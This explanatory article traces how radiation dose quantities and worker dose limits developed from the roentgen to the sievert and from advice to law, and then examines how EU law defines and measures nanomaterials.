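For X-rays of 30,000 electronvolts, compact bone absorbs roughly five times as much energy per gram as muscle, so an exposure of 100 roentgens would give muscle about 0.9 grays and bone about 4.5. At a million electronvolts, X-rays mostly scatter off electrons. A gram of bone has about as many electrons as a gram of muscle, so the same exposure would give both tissues a little over 0.9 grays. Two patients could have identical exposure readings while one's bone absorbed almost five times as much energy per gram as the other's.

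### Forty-one years from proposal to unit

The alternative to the roentgen was older than the roentgen. Mould lists a 1912 proposal by Theophil Christen, a Swiss doctor and physicist, to measure X-rays by the energy they deposit per unit of mass, a quantity physicists now call *absorbed dose*.

Christen's quantity was closer to what doctors needed, but it was very hard to measure directly, much harder than ionization. The obvious method is to measure how much the radiation warms the material, but a treatment that deposits 5 joules per kilogram, enough to redden skin, warms tissue by little more than a thousandth of a degree.

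The need to protect workers from mixed radiation revived the idea in the 1940s. Herbert Parker, a physicist who worked on radiation protection for the American atomic bomb project, proposed in 1945 that "biological dose" should equal physical dose multiplied by the radiation's *relative biological effectiveness*, or RBE. If one gray of neutrons does as much damage as five grays of X-rays, the neutrons have an RBE of 5. Parker called his unit of biological dose the *rem*, short for "roentgen equivalent man". In 1948 he proposed defining dose as the energy absorbed in the irradiated material, measured in *reps*, short for "roentgen equivalent physical".

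The rep (roentgen equivalent physical) had no fixed size because it was tied to the energy that a roentgen deposits, which depends on the material and on the estimate of the energy needed per ion pair. According to *Atomic Medicine*, people gave it values from about 80 to 100 ergs per gram (a gray is 10,000 ergs per gram). A dose of 100 reps was therefore a quarter more energy at the largest value than at the smallest.

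In 1950 the ICRU recommended expressing dose as energy absorbed per gram at the place of interest, but it kept the roentgen as a unit of "quantity or dose". Three years later, in Copenhagen, it adopted the *rad*, equal to exactly 100 ergs per gram, or 0.01 grays, in any material. According to Taylor, it did so because X-ray energies had risen far beyond anything people had imagined in the 1930s, and because a unit based on energy would also work for beta rays, alpha particles and neutrons.

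The rad was not yet practical, because hospitals still measured ionization and had no agreed figures for converting their readings into rads in different tissues. The ICRU knew this when it adopted the rad, and published the figures after its 1956 meeting. The change was easier because one roentgen of ordinary medical X-rays gives soft tissue about one rad. Doctors who had learned from experience how many roentgens a treatment needed could keep nearly the same numbers.

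### Keeping the roentgen and the word "dose"

At the Copenhagen meeting, the commission also discussed proposals from Dutch and British members to reword the definition of the roentgen. It accepted their arguments as valid and was unhappy with the existing wording, but it left the definition alone. Taylor reports that it feared radiologists would think their unit was being changed, which might cancel out any gain in precision. Some members also expected the rad to make the roentgen less important eventually, so they saw less reason to improve it.

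These were reasonable grounds for delay, since most treatments still used X-rays of moderate energy, for which the roentgen worked well. But because of the delay, "dose" now had two meanings. A rule that set a "maximum permissible dose" could be in roentgens, rads or rems, and nobody could tell which from the phrase alone.

In 1956 the ICRU wanted to call the quantity measured in roentgens "exposure" and keep "dose" for absorbed energy. Its sister body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), recommends how to protect people from radiation. Some ICRP members objected that existing laws already used "dose" with the roentgen. The two commissions compromised on "exposure dose". The ICRU kept the name in its next report, in 1959, but conceded that it could cause confusion.

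The ICRU dropped "dose" from the quantity's name in 1962, because by then most legal codes used the rad or the rem. The wording of earlier laws had delayed the clearer name by six years, although nobody disputed the physics.

An ad hoc committee had spent the intervening years reviewing every quantity in the field. It was told to put consistency ahead of history, and it could reject any existing quantity that got in the way. It blamed much of the confusion on the failure to say clearly what the roentgen was a unit *of*. People had come to treat "roentgens" as the name of a property as well as an amount. But the committee did not think its predecessors should have been stricter from the start. In its report, it quoted Bertrand Russell's remark on the growth of new disciplines, "too much rigor too early imposed stifles the imagination", and added that standards have to tighten eventually.

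The gray and the sievert replaced the rad and the rem in the international system of units, and by 1980 the ICRU was recommending them. One gray is 100 rads and one sievert is 100 rems, so this changed only the size of the units.

### Measured energy and judged harm

Absorbed dose is a physical quantity, so two laboratories that disagree about it can compare instruments and look for the mistake, as Taylor and Binks did in London. But one gray of alpha particles usually does much more biological damage than one gray of gamma rays, because an alpha particle deposits its energy along a very short, dense track. ICRU wrote in 1957 that the rad was as far as physical measurement could go.

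The measured RBE of a given type of radiation varies with the kind of damage, the size of the dose, how quickly the patient or animal receives it, and the amount of oxygen in the tissue. A rule for protecting workers needs a single number for each type of radiation, so the ICRU's 1957 report described the rem as resting on agreed values that were not necessarily measured. In 1962, the ICRU reserved "RBE" for experiments and named the agreed multiplier for protection the "quality factor".

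The ICRP introduced the present quantities in 1991. Otto (2025), in *Sensitivity of effective dose to changes in tissue weighting factors*, sets out the formulas. *Equivalent dose* applies to one organ or tissue, T:

**H_T = Σ w_R × D_T,R**

Here D_T,R is the average absorbed dose to the organ from radiation of type R, and w_R is the *radiation weighting factor* for that type. The sum runs over all the types of radiation that reach the organ. *Effective dose* combines the organs into one figure for the whole body:

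**E = Σ w_T × H_T**

The *tissue weighting factor*, w_T, reflects how much harm radiation does in that organ compared with the others. These factors add up to 1. Both H and E are in sieverts.

Suppose a worker receives 2 milligrays of gamma rays throughout the body, and breathes in dust that gives the lungs another 0.5 milligrays of alpha particles. The radiation weighting factor is 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles, so the equivalent dose to the lungs is

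(1 × 2) + (20 × 0.5) = 12 millisieverts.

Every other organ receives 2 millisieverts. The tissue weighting factor for the lungs is 0.12, which leaves 0.88 for the rest of the body:

E = (0.12 × 12) + (0.88 × 2) = 3.2 millisieverts.

Alpha particles supply a fifth of the energy that the lungs absorb, but five-sixths of the lungs' equivalent dose. If the committee had chosen a factor of 10 for alpha particles, the lungs' equivalent dose would be 7 millisieverts and the worker's effective dose would be 2.6 millisieverts. No instrument could show which set of doses was right, because the absorbed energy is the same in both cases.

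| Quantity | What it describes | Unit | Agreed factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Charge that X-rays or gamma rays free in air | Roentgen, or coulomb per kilogram | None |
| Absorbed dose | Energy deposited per unit mass of any material | Gray (formerly rad) | None |
| Equivalent dose | Absorbed dose to an organ, adjusted for type of radiation | Sievert (formerly rem) | w_R |
| Effective dose | Equivalent doses to all organs, adjusted for sensitivity | Sievert (formerly rem) | w_R and w_T |

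In 2007 the ICRP raised the weighting factor for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12 and cut the factor for the gonads from 0.20 to 0.08. An equivalent dose of 10 millisieverts to the breast alone counted as 0.5 millisieverts of effective dose under the old factors and 1.2 under the new ones.

Committees base these choices on evidence such as cancer rates among survivors of the atomic bombs, but the choices also depend on which harms the committee decides to include. *Fit for purpose* (Birschwilks, Azimzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by German radiation protection specialists, points out that the ICRP's measure of harm includes hereditary disease, although studies have still not demonstrated that parents' exposure causes it in humans. The ICRP bases its estimate of this risk partly on experiments with mice. The measure leaves out heart disease, for which evidence of harm at low doses is growing.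 The paper proposes removing hereditary effects and developing a way to include circulatory diseases, which could change the weighting factors again.

### Measuring what cannot be measured

Another practical problem is that a badge on a worker's chest cannot measure effective dose, because it covers organs throughout the body, averages over a reference man and a reference woman, and comes from computer models. The ICRU therefore defined *operational quantities*, which an instrument can measure at one point and which normally overestimate effective dose.

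For monitoring a room, the operational quantity is the dose 10 millimetres deep in an imaginary sphere of tissue-like material 30 centimetres across, as *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013) explains. For a person, it is the dose 10 millimetres into the body beneath the badge. Both include a quality factor for the type of radiation, so they too are in sieverts.

The operational quantities approximate effective dose poorly at some energies. *A dosimetry innovation using hybrid pixel detectors in interventional theatres* reports that they overestimate it by about a factor of two for X-rays below 100,000 electronvolts, the range used in medical imaging. For X-rays and gamma rays above 10 million electronvolts, they can underestimate it, which is the more dangerous error.

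In 2020 the ICRU and ICRP jointly proposed replacements in ICRU Report 95. The new quantities drop the sphere and use the same human body models and weighting factors as effective dose. For a beam striking a person from the front, the new operational quantity equals effective dose by definition. In principle, these changes remove both errors.

Users of the instruments have been less enthusiastic. Gilvin, presenting an assessment by the European Radiation Dosimetry Group, saw some advantages but expected significant costs for adapting instruments and badges. A nuclear industry working group reached a similar view in *Reflection on the proposed changes to dose quantities* (2021), which recognises a benefit for medicine and research but finds it very limited elsewhere. The objection from aviation is more basic. Airlines calculate their crews' doses from models, which scientists check with onboard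 instruments that measure the present quantity. DLR's *impact ICRU2020 on Aircrew and Space Dosimetry* (2023), from the German aerospace centre, warns that the new definitions would effectively rule out such checks.

Hospitals would notice the change most, because Birschwilks and colleagues expect readings for low-energy X-rays to fall by half even though staff would receive as much radiation as before. They worry that staff will take the lower numbers as a sign of safety and use less shielding. They also expect some countries to keep the old system because switching is expensive, which would make it harder to compare the records of workers who cross borders.

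Another objection is that the measured quantity would become less stable. When the ICRP revised its weighting factors in 2007, the operational quantities stayed the same, and most practitioners hardly noticed. Under Report 95, any new factors would also change the quantity that badges are supposed to measure. Otto, who works at the particle physics laboratory CERN and supports the reform, tested how serious this would be. He set each tissue weighting factor to zero or doubled it, adjusted the others to keep the total at 1, and recalculated effective dose.

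For X-rays and gamma rays above 50,000 electronvolts, most of these drastic changes altered the result by less than 5 per cent, which matters little given the limited accuracy of badges. At lower energies, changing the factor for the breast altered the result by up to 60 per cent, and changing the factor for skin altered it by up to 30 per cent. Otto replies that doses at these energies are small in absolute terms, and that the ICRP revises its recommendations only about once in a generation. His results answer the objection for most workers, but less convincingly for those who work mainly with low-energy X-rays, including many of the hospital staff whose doses Report 95 is meant to estimate better.

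In June 2026, Hajek, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Advancing Radiation Protection* that the decision on whether to adopt the new quantities had yet to be made. The International Atomic Energy Agency had prepared a technical document on the consequences and was planning workshops in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region.

The ICRP is reviewing its whole system and plans to replace its 2007 recommendations around 2030. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* names simplification as a central aim, which may be hard to reconcile with adding new diseases to the calculation. In April 2025, the group reviewing the radiation weighting factors expected to have a draft ready for critical review in 2026 (ICRP, *C1 Meeting Summary*, 2025). By May 2026, that date had moved to 2027 (ICRP, 2026).

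## How radiation limits moved from advice to law

A radiation limit is the largest amount that an adviser recommends or a law allows. Choosing one takes a judgement about harm as well as a way of measuring, so a limit can change while the unit stays the same. In 1934 an international committee and an American one both stated limits for X-ray workers in roentgens, but the international limit was twice the American one.

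### A hundredth of an erythema dose

The first numerical limit for X-ray workers predates the roentgen unit. In September 1924 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a *tolerance dose*, an amount a worker could receive without risk of injury. He set it at one hundredth of an erythema dose (the amount that reddens skin) per month.

The German doctor Hermann Wintz, helped by the physicist Walther Rump, explained Mutscheller's reasoning in the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931). Mutscheller had studied several well-equipped X-ray departments and found that their staff absorbed about a hundredth of an erythema dose a month. At 200 working hours a month, they would take 100 months, or 20,000 hours, to accumulate one erythema dose. He concluded that radiation this weak was harmless.

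This was weak evidence, because it came from places with good protection and covered only a few years of exposure. The early X-ray workers who had lost fingers or died could have shown how much was too much, but Wintz thought their doses were impossible to reconstruct. Reddening was also a poor guide to slow injury. Wintz noted that people in less well-protected departments had received about a hundred times Mutscheller's dose without any effect on their skin, but their blood had changed.

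Two other estimates were close to Mutscheller's 0.12 erythema doses a year. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert suggested 0.1 in 1925, and the English radiologist Alfred Barclay and his assistant Sidney Cox suggested 0.08 in 1928. In the history *Pandora's Box*, the Swedish radiation protection specialist Lindell (2019) finds this agreement surprising, since the researchers apparently did not know one another and all relied on very uncertain assumptions. Barclay and Cox had reported a case in which someone tolerated about 25 times the limit they suggested for six years.

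Mutscheller's limit also had no fixed size. Judging by the German survey of 1924, a hundredth of an erythema dose could be anything from 3 to 11 German R. After 1928, radiologists could replace this range with a single figure in roentgens. They used an average erythema dose of 550 German R, from an earlier enquiry by the German radiologist Hans Küstner. That is about 600 of the new roentgens, so the tolerance dose became

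600 / 100 = 6 roentgens per month.

The new unit made the limit easier to check, but it did not settle what the limit should be. The lowest monthly estimate Wintz collected was 1 roentgen. From his own experience, he considered about 60 roentgens a month safe, which was ten times Mutscheller's dose. He still based his lead calculations on roughly Mutscheller's figure, because he thought a safety standard should not be too lax. He doubted that anyone could determine an exactly harmless dose, and used the word "harmless" for a dose that caused no change doctors could detect.

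### The advisory limits of 1934

The American committee on X-ray and radium protection, which Lauriston Taylor chaired, divided the 6 roentgens by 25 working days:

6 / 25 = 0.24 roentgens per day.

The committee rounded this down to 0.1, which Lindell attributes partly to caution. Mutscheller had suggested working from 4 roentgens a month, since soft X-rays take fewer roentgens to redden skin. The committee also thought even 0.2 would look too precise for such uncertain evidence.

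The ICRP, then a small committee that met only at radiology congresses, started from the same data and rounded to 0.2. The recommendation it adopted at Zurich in July 1934 stated that a person in normal health could apparently tolerate this much X-radiation a day, but gave no figure for radium's gamma rays. National Academies Press' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the American limit to 1936, but Lindell and *Radiation Standards Setting Organizations and Their Roles* both give 1934.

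Neither limit was law. *Radiation Standards Setting Organizations* describes both committees as private groups whose recommendations are purely advisory. The Bureau of Standards published the American committee's reports as official-looking handbooks, but Taylor, quoted by Lindell, said they "officially carried no weight whatever". Employers could still choose to follow the advice, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied the limit of 0.1 roentgens a day to its workers.

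### Mutations and the end of the tolerance dose

Genetic research had already cast doubt on the idea of a tolerance dose. In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller reported that X-rays caused mutations that fruit flies passed on to their offspring. Radiation can alter the cells that produce eggs or sperm even when a worker's skin and blood look normal, so healthy staff did not prove that a dose was harmless.

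Mutations also raised the possibility that no dose of radiation was safe. If a small dose has a small chance of causing a mutation, halving the dose halves the chance but does not remove it. A committee setting a limit then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Protection committees took little account of this until the 1950s. In 1954 the American committee replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose". A later statement on its new permissible levels, in a National Bureau of Standards (NBS) handbook, said that the risk to an individual, however small, was "believed not to be zero". It concluded that the dose to the whole population also needed to be controlled. Even if each person's risk is small, exposing more people is likely to harm more of them.

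According to Lindell, the limits of the 1930s were high because committees were guarding against burns and blood damage, and nobody then expected much risk of cancer or hereditary injury.

### Lead, distance and working hours

Doctors could protect X-ray staff without measuring a dose. In 1913 the German Roentgen Society issued a leaflet for employers to hang in X-ray departments (D.R.G., 1913). It required at least 2 millimetres of lead between staff and the tube during long exposures. Staff could refuse to work without adequate protection, and employers were not to dismiss them for it. Lindell thinks these rules would have prevented all radiation damage among staff if people had followed them.

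In Britain, newspaper reports of radiologists' deaths led Robert Knox, chairman of the British Röntgen Society, to write to *The Times* in March 1921 asking for an inquiry. A committee published its first recommendations in July. It recommended that staff work no more than seven hours a day, have Sundays and two half-days off each week and a month's holiday a year, and spend their free time outdoors as much as possible. The committee gave detailed instructions for shielding but set no maximum dose.

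The ICRP's first recommendations, in 1928, largely followed the British ones. They called for shorter hours to reduce exposure, and for fresh air, which the committee hoped would help staff resist infections if radiation had damaged their blood. Even darkrooms were to have windows. The shielding was to be tested by having someone with dark-adapted eyes hold a fluorescent screen where the operator normally stood. The screen was not to glow appreciably.

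Compliance with rules like these was easy to check, but it did not guarantee any particular dose. The international rules set the thickness of lead by the tube's voltage, for example 1.5 millimetres at up to 100,000 volts and 4 millimetres at 200,000. They did not account for the current, although ten times the current produces ten times the radiation. Wintz calculated that offsetting this increase at 100,000 volts would take another 0.7 millimetres of lead.

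The dose also depended on distance from the tube. Two German researchers, Glocker and Reuss, measured the radiation 30 centimetres from an 80,000-volt tube. Even behind 2 millimetres of lead, more than the international rules required, they found over four times the tolerance dose. An operator 1.5 metres away behind the same lead would have received about a twenty-fifth as much, well below the tolerance dose.

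### The first enforceable dose limits

Governments made protective duties binding decades before they enforced dose limits. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* mentions an 1899 proposal for states to license radiographers. Denmark required a licence for X-ray work from 1907, but Lindell reports that few people seem to have complied. Italy and the Soviet Union issued protection rules in 1925, and a 1930 Danish Act gave the interior minister power to regulate X-ray installations and the use of radium.

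One set of national rules in the League of Nations' 1931 survey did include a dose limit. It barred staff from accumulating an erythema dose in less than 10,000 hours, which allowed them twice Mutscheller's rate. These rules may not have been law, because the survey mixes government regulations with rules from professional societies.

Radium paint injured women who painted luminous dials, because they pointed their brushes with their lips and swallowed some of the radium. A limit on X-rays, measured in roentgens, could not protect them from this, so in 1940 the American committee recommended that nobody should have more than 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body.

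In 1947, Britain regulated factories that used luminous paint. A minister later told Parliament that the regulations applied to 35 factories and required periodic medical examinations and periodic tests of workers' exposure with photographic film (Hansard, 1956). He did not mention a maximum dose, so the regulations may have obliged employers to measure exposure without limiting it. In November 1955, the government was still drafting rules for factories that used radioactive materials for other purposes (Hansard, 1955).

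By 1955, East Germany had a binding rule that referred to a maximum dose. Regulations in the country's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1955), forbade X-ray staff to hold the film in a patient's mouth during a dental X-ray, because a single exposure could exceed the maximum permissible weekly dose. Other technical staff had to stand where measurements showed the least radiation. The regulations were more than advice, because labour inspectors could examine records of helpers' hours and district inspectorates could grant exemptions.

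The better-known American limits took effect two years later, in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission's Standards for Protection Against Radiation, known as 10 CFR Part 20, generally limited workers' whole-body dose to 0.3 rems a week. The Commission could enforce this limit on companies and laboratories it licensed to use nuclear materials. The National Bureau of Standards had no power to enforce limits, though Taylor recalls in the Bureau's history that, apart from medical uses, no other federal agency took a serious interest in radiation until the early 1950s. The Commission's standards did not cover ordinary X-ray machines, which were left to the states.

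State governments often based their X-ray codes on the American committee's recommendations, but advice written for doctors did not always work as law. The committee recommended filtering soft rays out of the beam in most diagnostic examinations. X-rays of the breast needed much less filtering, so a code that copied the recommendation without exceptions would have banned a useful way to look for cancer.

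Hong Kong also adopted a dose limit, under its Commissioner of Labour's *Factories and Industrial Undertakings (Radiation) Special Regulations* (1957). If a worker appeared to have exceeded the limit, the Commissioner could order the employer to move that worker to a job without exposure.

In February 1959 the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, issued its basic safety standards. These obliged the six member states to write limits into their own laws. They allowed a worker to accumulate an average of 5 rems for each year over the age of 18, so by 30 the total could be

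5 × (30 − 18) = 60 rems.

Britain, which was not a member, regulated sealed radioactive sources and X-ray machines in factories in 1961. The Ministry of Labour's *Ionising Radiations (Sealed Sources) (Radiation Dose Record) Order* (1961) specified what employers had to write in each worker's dose record from February 1962.

The table converts the main limits to approximate millisieverts a year, counting one roentgen or one rem as 10 millisieverts. The conversions from roentgens are rough because the roentgen measures radiation in air.

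| Year | Limit for workers | Approximate millisieverts a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Mutscheller: 0.01 erythema doses a month | 700 | Proposal |
| 1934 | ICRP: 0.2 roentgens a day | 500 | Advice |
| 1934 | American committee: 0.1 roentgens a day | 250 | Advice |
| 1957 | Atomic Energy Commission: 0.3 rems a week | 150 | Law |
| 1959 | Euratom: average of 5 rems a year | 50 | Binding on member states |
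| 1990 | ICRP: average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years | 20 | Advice |
| 2000 | Britain: 20 millisieverts a year | 20 | Law |

### Who sets the limits now

The ICRP still has no legal authority, but most governments start from its recommendations. It recommended the present figure of 20 millisieverts in 1990, and Britain adopted it in *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 1999*, which took effect on 1 January 2000. The current British regulations keep the limit of 20 millisieverts of effective dose in a calendar year and normally set the same limit for the equivalent dose to the lens of the eye. Employers must also reduce doses below the limits where reasonably practicable, so shielding and working practices remain separate legal duties.

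In the European Union, a 2013 Euratom directive sets the basic standards and each member state makes its own law. Germany overhauled its legislation in 2017 to carry out the directive, according to the Bundesregierung's *Verordnung zur weiteren Modernisierung des Strahlenschutzrechts*. The United States did not follow the ICRP's reduction. Its limit was still 50 millisieverts in 2025, when a presidential order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk.

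From the late 1960s, critics accused the ICRP and the American committee of favouring the nuclear industry. They pointed out that the same people sat on several supposedly independent bodies, and one critic called Taylor "the leading hat wearer of them all". Dimitrokali and Rentetzi report that Taylor usually replied by appealing to the scientists' integrity. That may answer a charge of dishonesty, but it does not justify letting a private committee decide how much risk a worker has to accept.

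## What counts as a nanomaterial under European Union law

It is much less obvious which materials a rule on nanomaterials covers than whom a limit on X-rays covers. The X-ray limit applies to anyone who works with an X-ray machine, and those machines are usually easy to recognize. But two white powders can look identical and have the same chemical formula, yet only one may be a nanomaterial, because its particles are smaller. Someone has to measure the particles to find out whether the nanomaterials rule applies.

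### Why small particles can behave differently

A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is very roughly 80,000 nm thick. Cutting a solid into nanoscale pieces greatly increases its total surface area. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres, but if it is cut into cubes 100 nm across, the total is 60 square metres, 100,000 times as much. Chemical reactions between a solid and its surroundings happen at the surface, so a fine powder can react much faster than a lump of the same substance. At the smallest sizes, quantum effects can also change a material's properties abruptly.

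Small particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones do not. *25 years of research and regulation* (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, 2025) reports that some nanoparticles can pass from the lungs into the blood, and that researchers have documented movement from the olfactory bulb, behind the nose, into the rest of the brain. Nanoparticles of metals and metal oxides were more toxic than larger particles of the same substance in some tests, but not in others. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, accepted in 2011 that nano size alone has no consistent causal link with hazard, according to a question-and-answer text published by EUbusiness.

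Chemicals law normally identifies a substance by its composition, so a company could use safety tests on a coarse powder to register a fine one. Legislators who want separate information about the fine powder have to define which powders count as fine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the nanoscale as "approximately" 1 to 100 nm. That is precise enough for researchers, but it would not settle a dispute between a company and an inspector over whether 108 nm is included.

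### The definition of 2011

The European Parliament called for a definition in April 2009, and the European Commission supplied one in its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial*. A material is a nanomaterial if it contains particles and at least 50 per cent of them, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nm. One dimension in that range is enough, so a flake 5,000 nm wide and 20 nm thick counts towards the 50 per cent. The particles can be natural, manufactured or produced incidentally, as in welding fumes.

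Small particles tend to stick together. The recommendation distinguishes *agglomerates*, whose particles are weakly bound, from *aggregates*, whose particles are strongly bound or fused. In both cases, the size of the particles inside determines whether the material qualifies, so a clump 2,000 nm across made of 30 nm particles is a nanomaterial. The Commission reasoned that bound particles may keep their special properties, and that some may break free later.

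The 50 per cent threshold was a compromise. The Commission's scientific advisers had suggested a statistical approach with a threshold of 0.15 per cent. The Commission rejected this because it would have covered too many ordinary materials, but it allowed lawmakers to choose a figure between 1 and 50 per cent where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it.

Companies could also identify a nanomaterial by its surface area. A powder qualified if it had more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre of solid, the figure for spheres or cubes exactly 100 nm across. A powder that didn't exceed this threshold still qualified if its particle count was 50 per cent or more. Under the recommendation, three forms of carbon also qualified even when they were thinner than 1 nm: fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-wall carbon nanotubes.

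None of this was binding until legislators wrote it into a law.

### Half the particles, a thousandth of the mass

Counting particles gives a very different picture of a powder from weighing them. Suppose a powder is a mixture of spheres 50 nm and 500 nm across, all of the same density. A large sphere has ten times the diameter of a small one, so it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times the mass. If 51 of every 100 spheres are small, and a small sphere has a mass of 1, the small ones make up

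51 / (51 + 49 × 1,000) = 0.00104

of the total, or about 0.1 per cent. The powder is a nanomaterial, although 99.9 per cent of its mass consists of particles far above the size limit.

With 49 small spheres in every 100, the powder is not a nanomaterial, and the small spheres make up 0.096 per cent of its mass instead of 0.104. A laboratory measuring mass would have to detect a difference of less than 0.01 percentage points to classify both powders correctly. *Toward Advancing Nano-Object Count Metrology* describes the same problem in real instruments. Their results by volume often differ by more than 1 per cent, and a difference of that size can exceed 50 per cent after conversion to particle numbers.

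Chemical industry associations in Europe and America had proposed thresholds of 10 per cent by mass. In this mixture, such a threshold would require more than 99 per cent of the spheres to be small. The Commission based its threshold on the number of particles because a few large particles can make up most of a material's mass even when most of its particles are small. A grain one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nm.

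### What changed in 2022

The European Commission was supposed to review the definition by December 2014. It finished in June 2022, after three technical reports and a consultation that drew 137 responses, more than half of them from industry. The Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) gives the reasons for each change. The size range of 1 to 100 nm and the practice of counting particles by number stayed the same.

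| Element | 2011 | 2022 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | "Containing" particles | "Consisting of" solid particles | A product does not become a nanomaterial because one ingredient is one, and droplets and bubbles have no stable size |
| Clumps | Count the particles inside | Count them if they are "identifiable" | The boundaries between fused particles can be very hard to see |
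| Threshold | 50%, or as low as 1% in specific cases | Always 50% | A material should not be a nanomaterial under one law and an ordinary one under another |
| Particles thinner than 1 nm | Three named forms of carbon | Any rod or plate thinner than 1 nm and more than 100 nm long or wide | Other substances form similar shapes |
| Surface area, per cubic centimetre | Above 60 m² can show that a material is a nanomaterial | Below 6 m² shows that it is not | Pores inside particles can inflate the figure |
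| Very large particles | No special rule | Laboratories can ignore those with at least two dimensions above 100,000 nm | Makes measurement easier |

Some of these changes affected only the wording. For example, the French, German and Italian versions of the 2011 text used words for "contain", while the Dutch and Danish versions already used words for "consist of". Other changes altered which materials qualify. The 2011 text named fullerenes as nanomaterials, but they no longer count because they are single molecules, which the new text excludes.

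The new surface-area rule can also exclude a powder that meets the particle count. If the large spheres in the earlier mixture were 5,000 nm across instead of 500, the powder would have only 1.2 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. It would not be a nanomaterial under the 2022 text, even though 51 per cent of its particles would be small. The Commission relied on NanoDefine, an EU-funded project on how to identify nanomaterials, which had checked a large set of industrial materials and found none that the two tests classified differently. The rule is therefore safe for powders like those, but it could exclude an unusual mixture that meets the count.

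### One powder, three instruments

An electron microscope produces images in which a technician or software can measure particles one by one. Dynamic light scattering passes a laser beam through particles suspended in a liquid. Small particles move faster than large ones, so the light they scatter flickers faster, and a computer calculates particle size from the flicker. In the surface-area method, nitrogen gas sticks to the powder, and the amount that sticks indicates the powder's surface area.

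Here is what each method would find in the original mixture, with 51 per cent of the spheres at 50 nm and the rest at 500 nm:

- A complete count under the microscope would show that the powder is a nanomaterial.
- Light scattering would give a size near 500 nm, because the large spheres scatter nearly all the light.
- The surface-area method would give about 12 square metres per cubic centimetre, the same as for a powder made only of 495 nm spheres. That is too low to identify a nanomaterial under the 2011 text and too high to rule one out under the 2022 text.

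Only the microscope gives the right answer, but nobody can count every particle in a powder. A technician who measured 500 spheres chosen at random would, by chance, find fewer than half of them small about three times in ten. She would have to measure about 10,000 to reduce that risk to 2 per cent. Other methods can measure far more particles. A sample for one type of centrifuge can contain around 100 billion, according to *Validity range of centrifuges for the regulation of nanomaterials*, but the instrument measures volume or weight, which someone has to convert into particle numbers.

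Clumps cause a separate problem. Light scattering and centrifuges treat a clump as one large particle, so technicians first try to break clumps up with ultrasound. Too little leaves them intact, and too much can damage the particles or make them clump again. The microscope can show the particles inside a clump, but somebody still has to decide which ones to count. Rauscher, Kestens and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance on the implementation of the Commission Recommendation 2022/C 229/01*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduce a single image of zinc oxide analysed under four counting rules:

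| What the analyst counts | Particles in the image |
|---|---|
| Only particles on their own | 2 |
| Each clump as one particle | 7 |
| Particles inside agglomerates, but each aggregate as one | 41 |
| All identifiable particles | 104 |

Under EU law since 2022, an aggregate counts as one particle if nobody can make out the boundaries between the particles inside it. A better microscope could therefore make an ordinary powder legally a nanomaterial by revealing those smaller particles, even though the powder itself hadn't changed.

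Particle shape also affects the size calculated from surface area. *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?* (Babick, Mielke and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements of a yellow pigment with elongated particles, which NanoDefine tested. The pigment's surface area was 93 square metres per cubic centimetre, which would correspond to spheres 65 nm across, but its median width under the microscope was 39 nm. Both figures are below 100 nm, but a calculation that assumes spheres can differ this much from the width that counts in law.

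Different methods can give different sizes even for a carefully characterised sample. For silica in water, Rauscher and colleagues list a median of 83.5 nm by electron microscope and figures of 89.5 and 93 nm from light scattering, depending on how the computer analyses the data. All three figures are below 100 nm, so the disagreement has no legal effect. But if a similar product had a median of 95 nm under the microscope, the same proportional gap could put the light-scattering result at 106 nm.

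NanoDefine's solution was to use the methods in sequence, with electron microscopy as the reference. Under the 2023 guidance, a median of 100 nm or less from a suitable quick method is normally enough to classify a powder as a nanomaterial. Quick methods tend to miss small particles, so a larger median doesn't rule out a nanomaterial, and the company then needs electron microscopy. Surface area can only be used to rule a nanomaterial out. This procedure settles the classification of many powders whose particles are clearly small or clearly large. Powders near the threshold can still be disputed, and the guidance calls them borderline materials because different methods can classify them differently.

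### Four laws and four definitions

The EU adopted its Cosmetics Regulation on 30 November 2009, nearly two years before the common definition of a nanomaterial.

| Law | What it covers | 50% threshold? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics Regulation, 2009 | Intentionally manufactured materials that do not dissolve or that persist in the body, with an external dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nm | No | Companies must generally notify the Commission before sale and put "(nano)" on the label |
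| Biocidal Products Regulation, 2012 | Natural or manufactured substances that meet the 2011 criteria | Yes | Approval of a pesticide or disinfectant ingredient does not cover its nano form unless it explicitly includes it |
| Novel Foods Regulation, 2015 | "Engineered nanomaterials", which producers make intentionally | No | The food needs authorisation before sale |
| REACH annexes, 2018 | "Nanoforms" of natural or manufactured substances that meet the 2011 criteria | Yes | Companies must supply information on each nanoform's size, shape and surface |

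The requirements for nanoforms in REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, became mandatory on 1 January 2020. Neither REACH nor the biocides law used the option to lower the threshold or to identify nanomaterials by surface area.

The same material can have a different status under REACH and the cosmetics law. A porous grain 2,000 nm across with pores 10 nm wide is not a nanoform under REACH, but its internal structure could bring it under the cosmetics law. An insoluble powder with 30 per cent of its particles below 100 nm is not a nanoform under REACH either. The cosmetics law has no threshold for the share of small particles, so a company that puts the powder in a face cream cannot rely on the 30 per cent figure to avoid notifying it.

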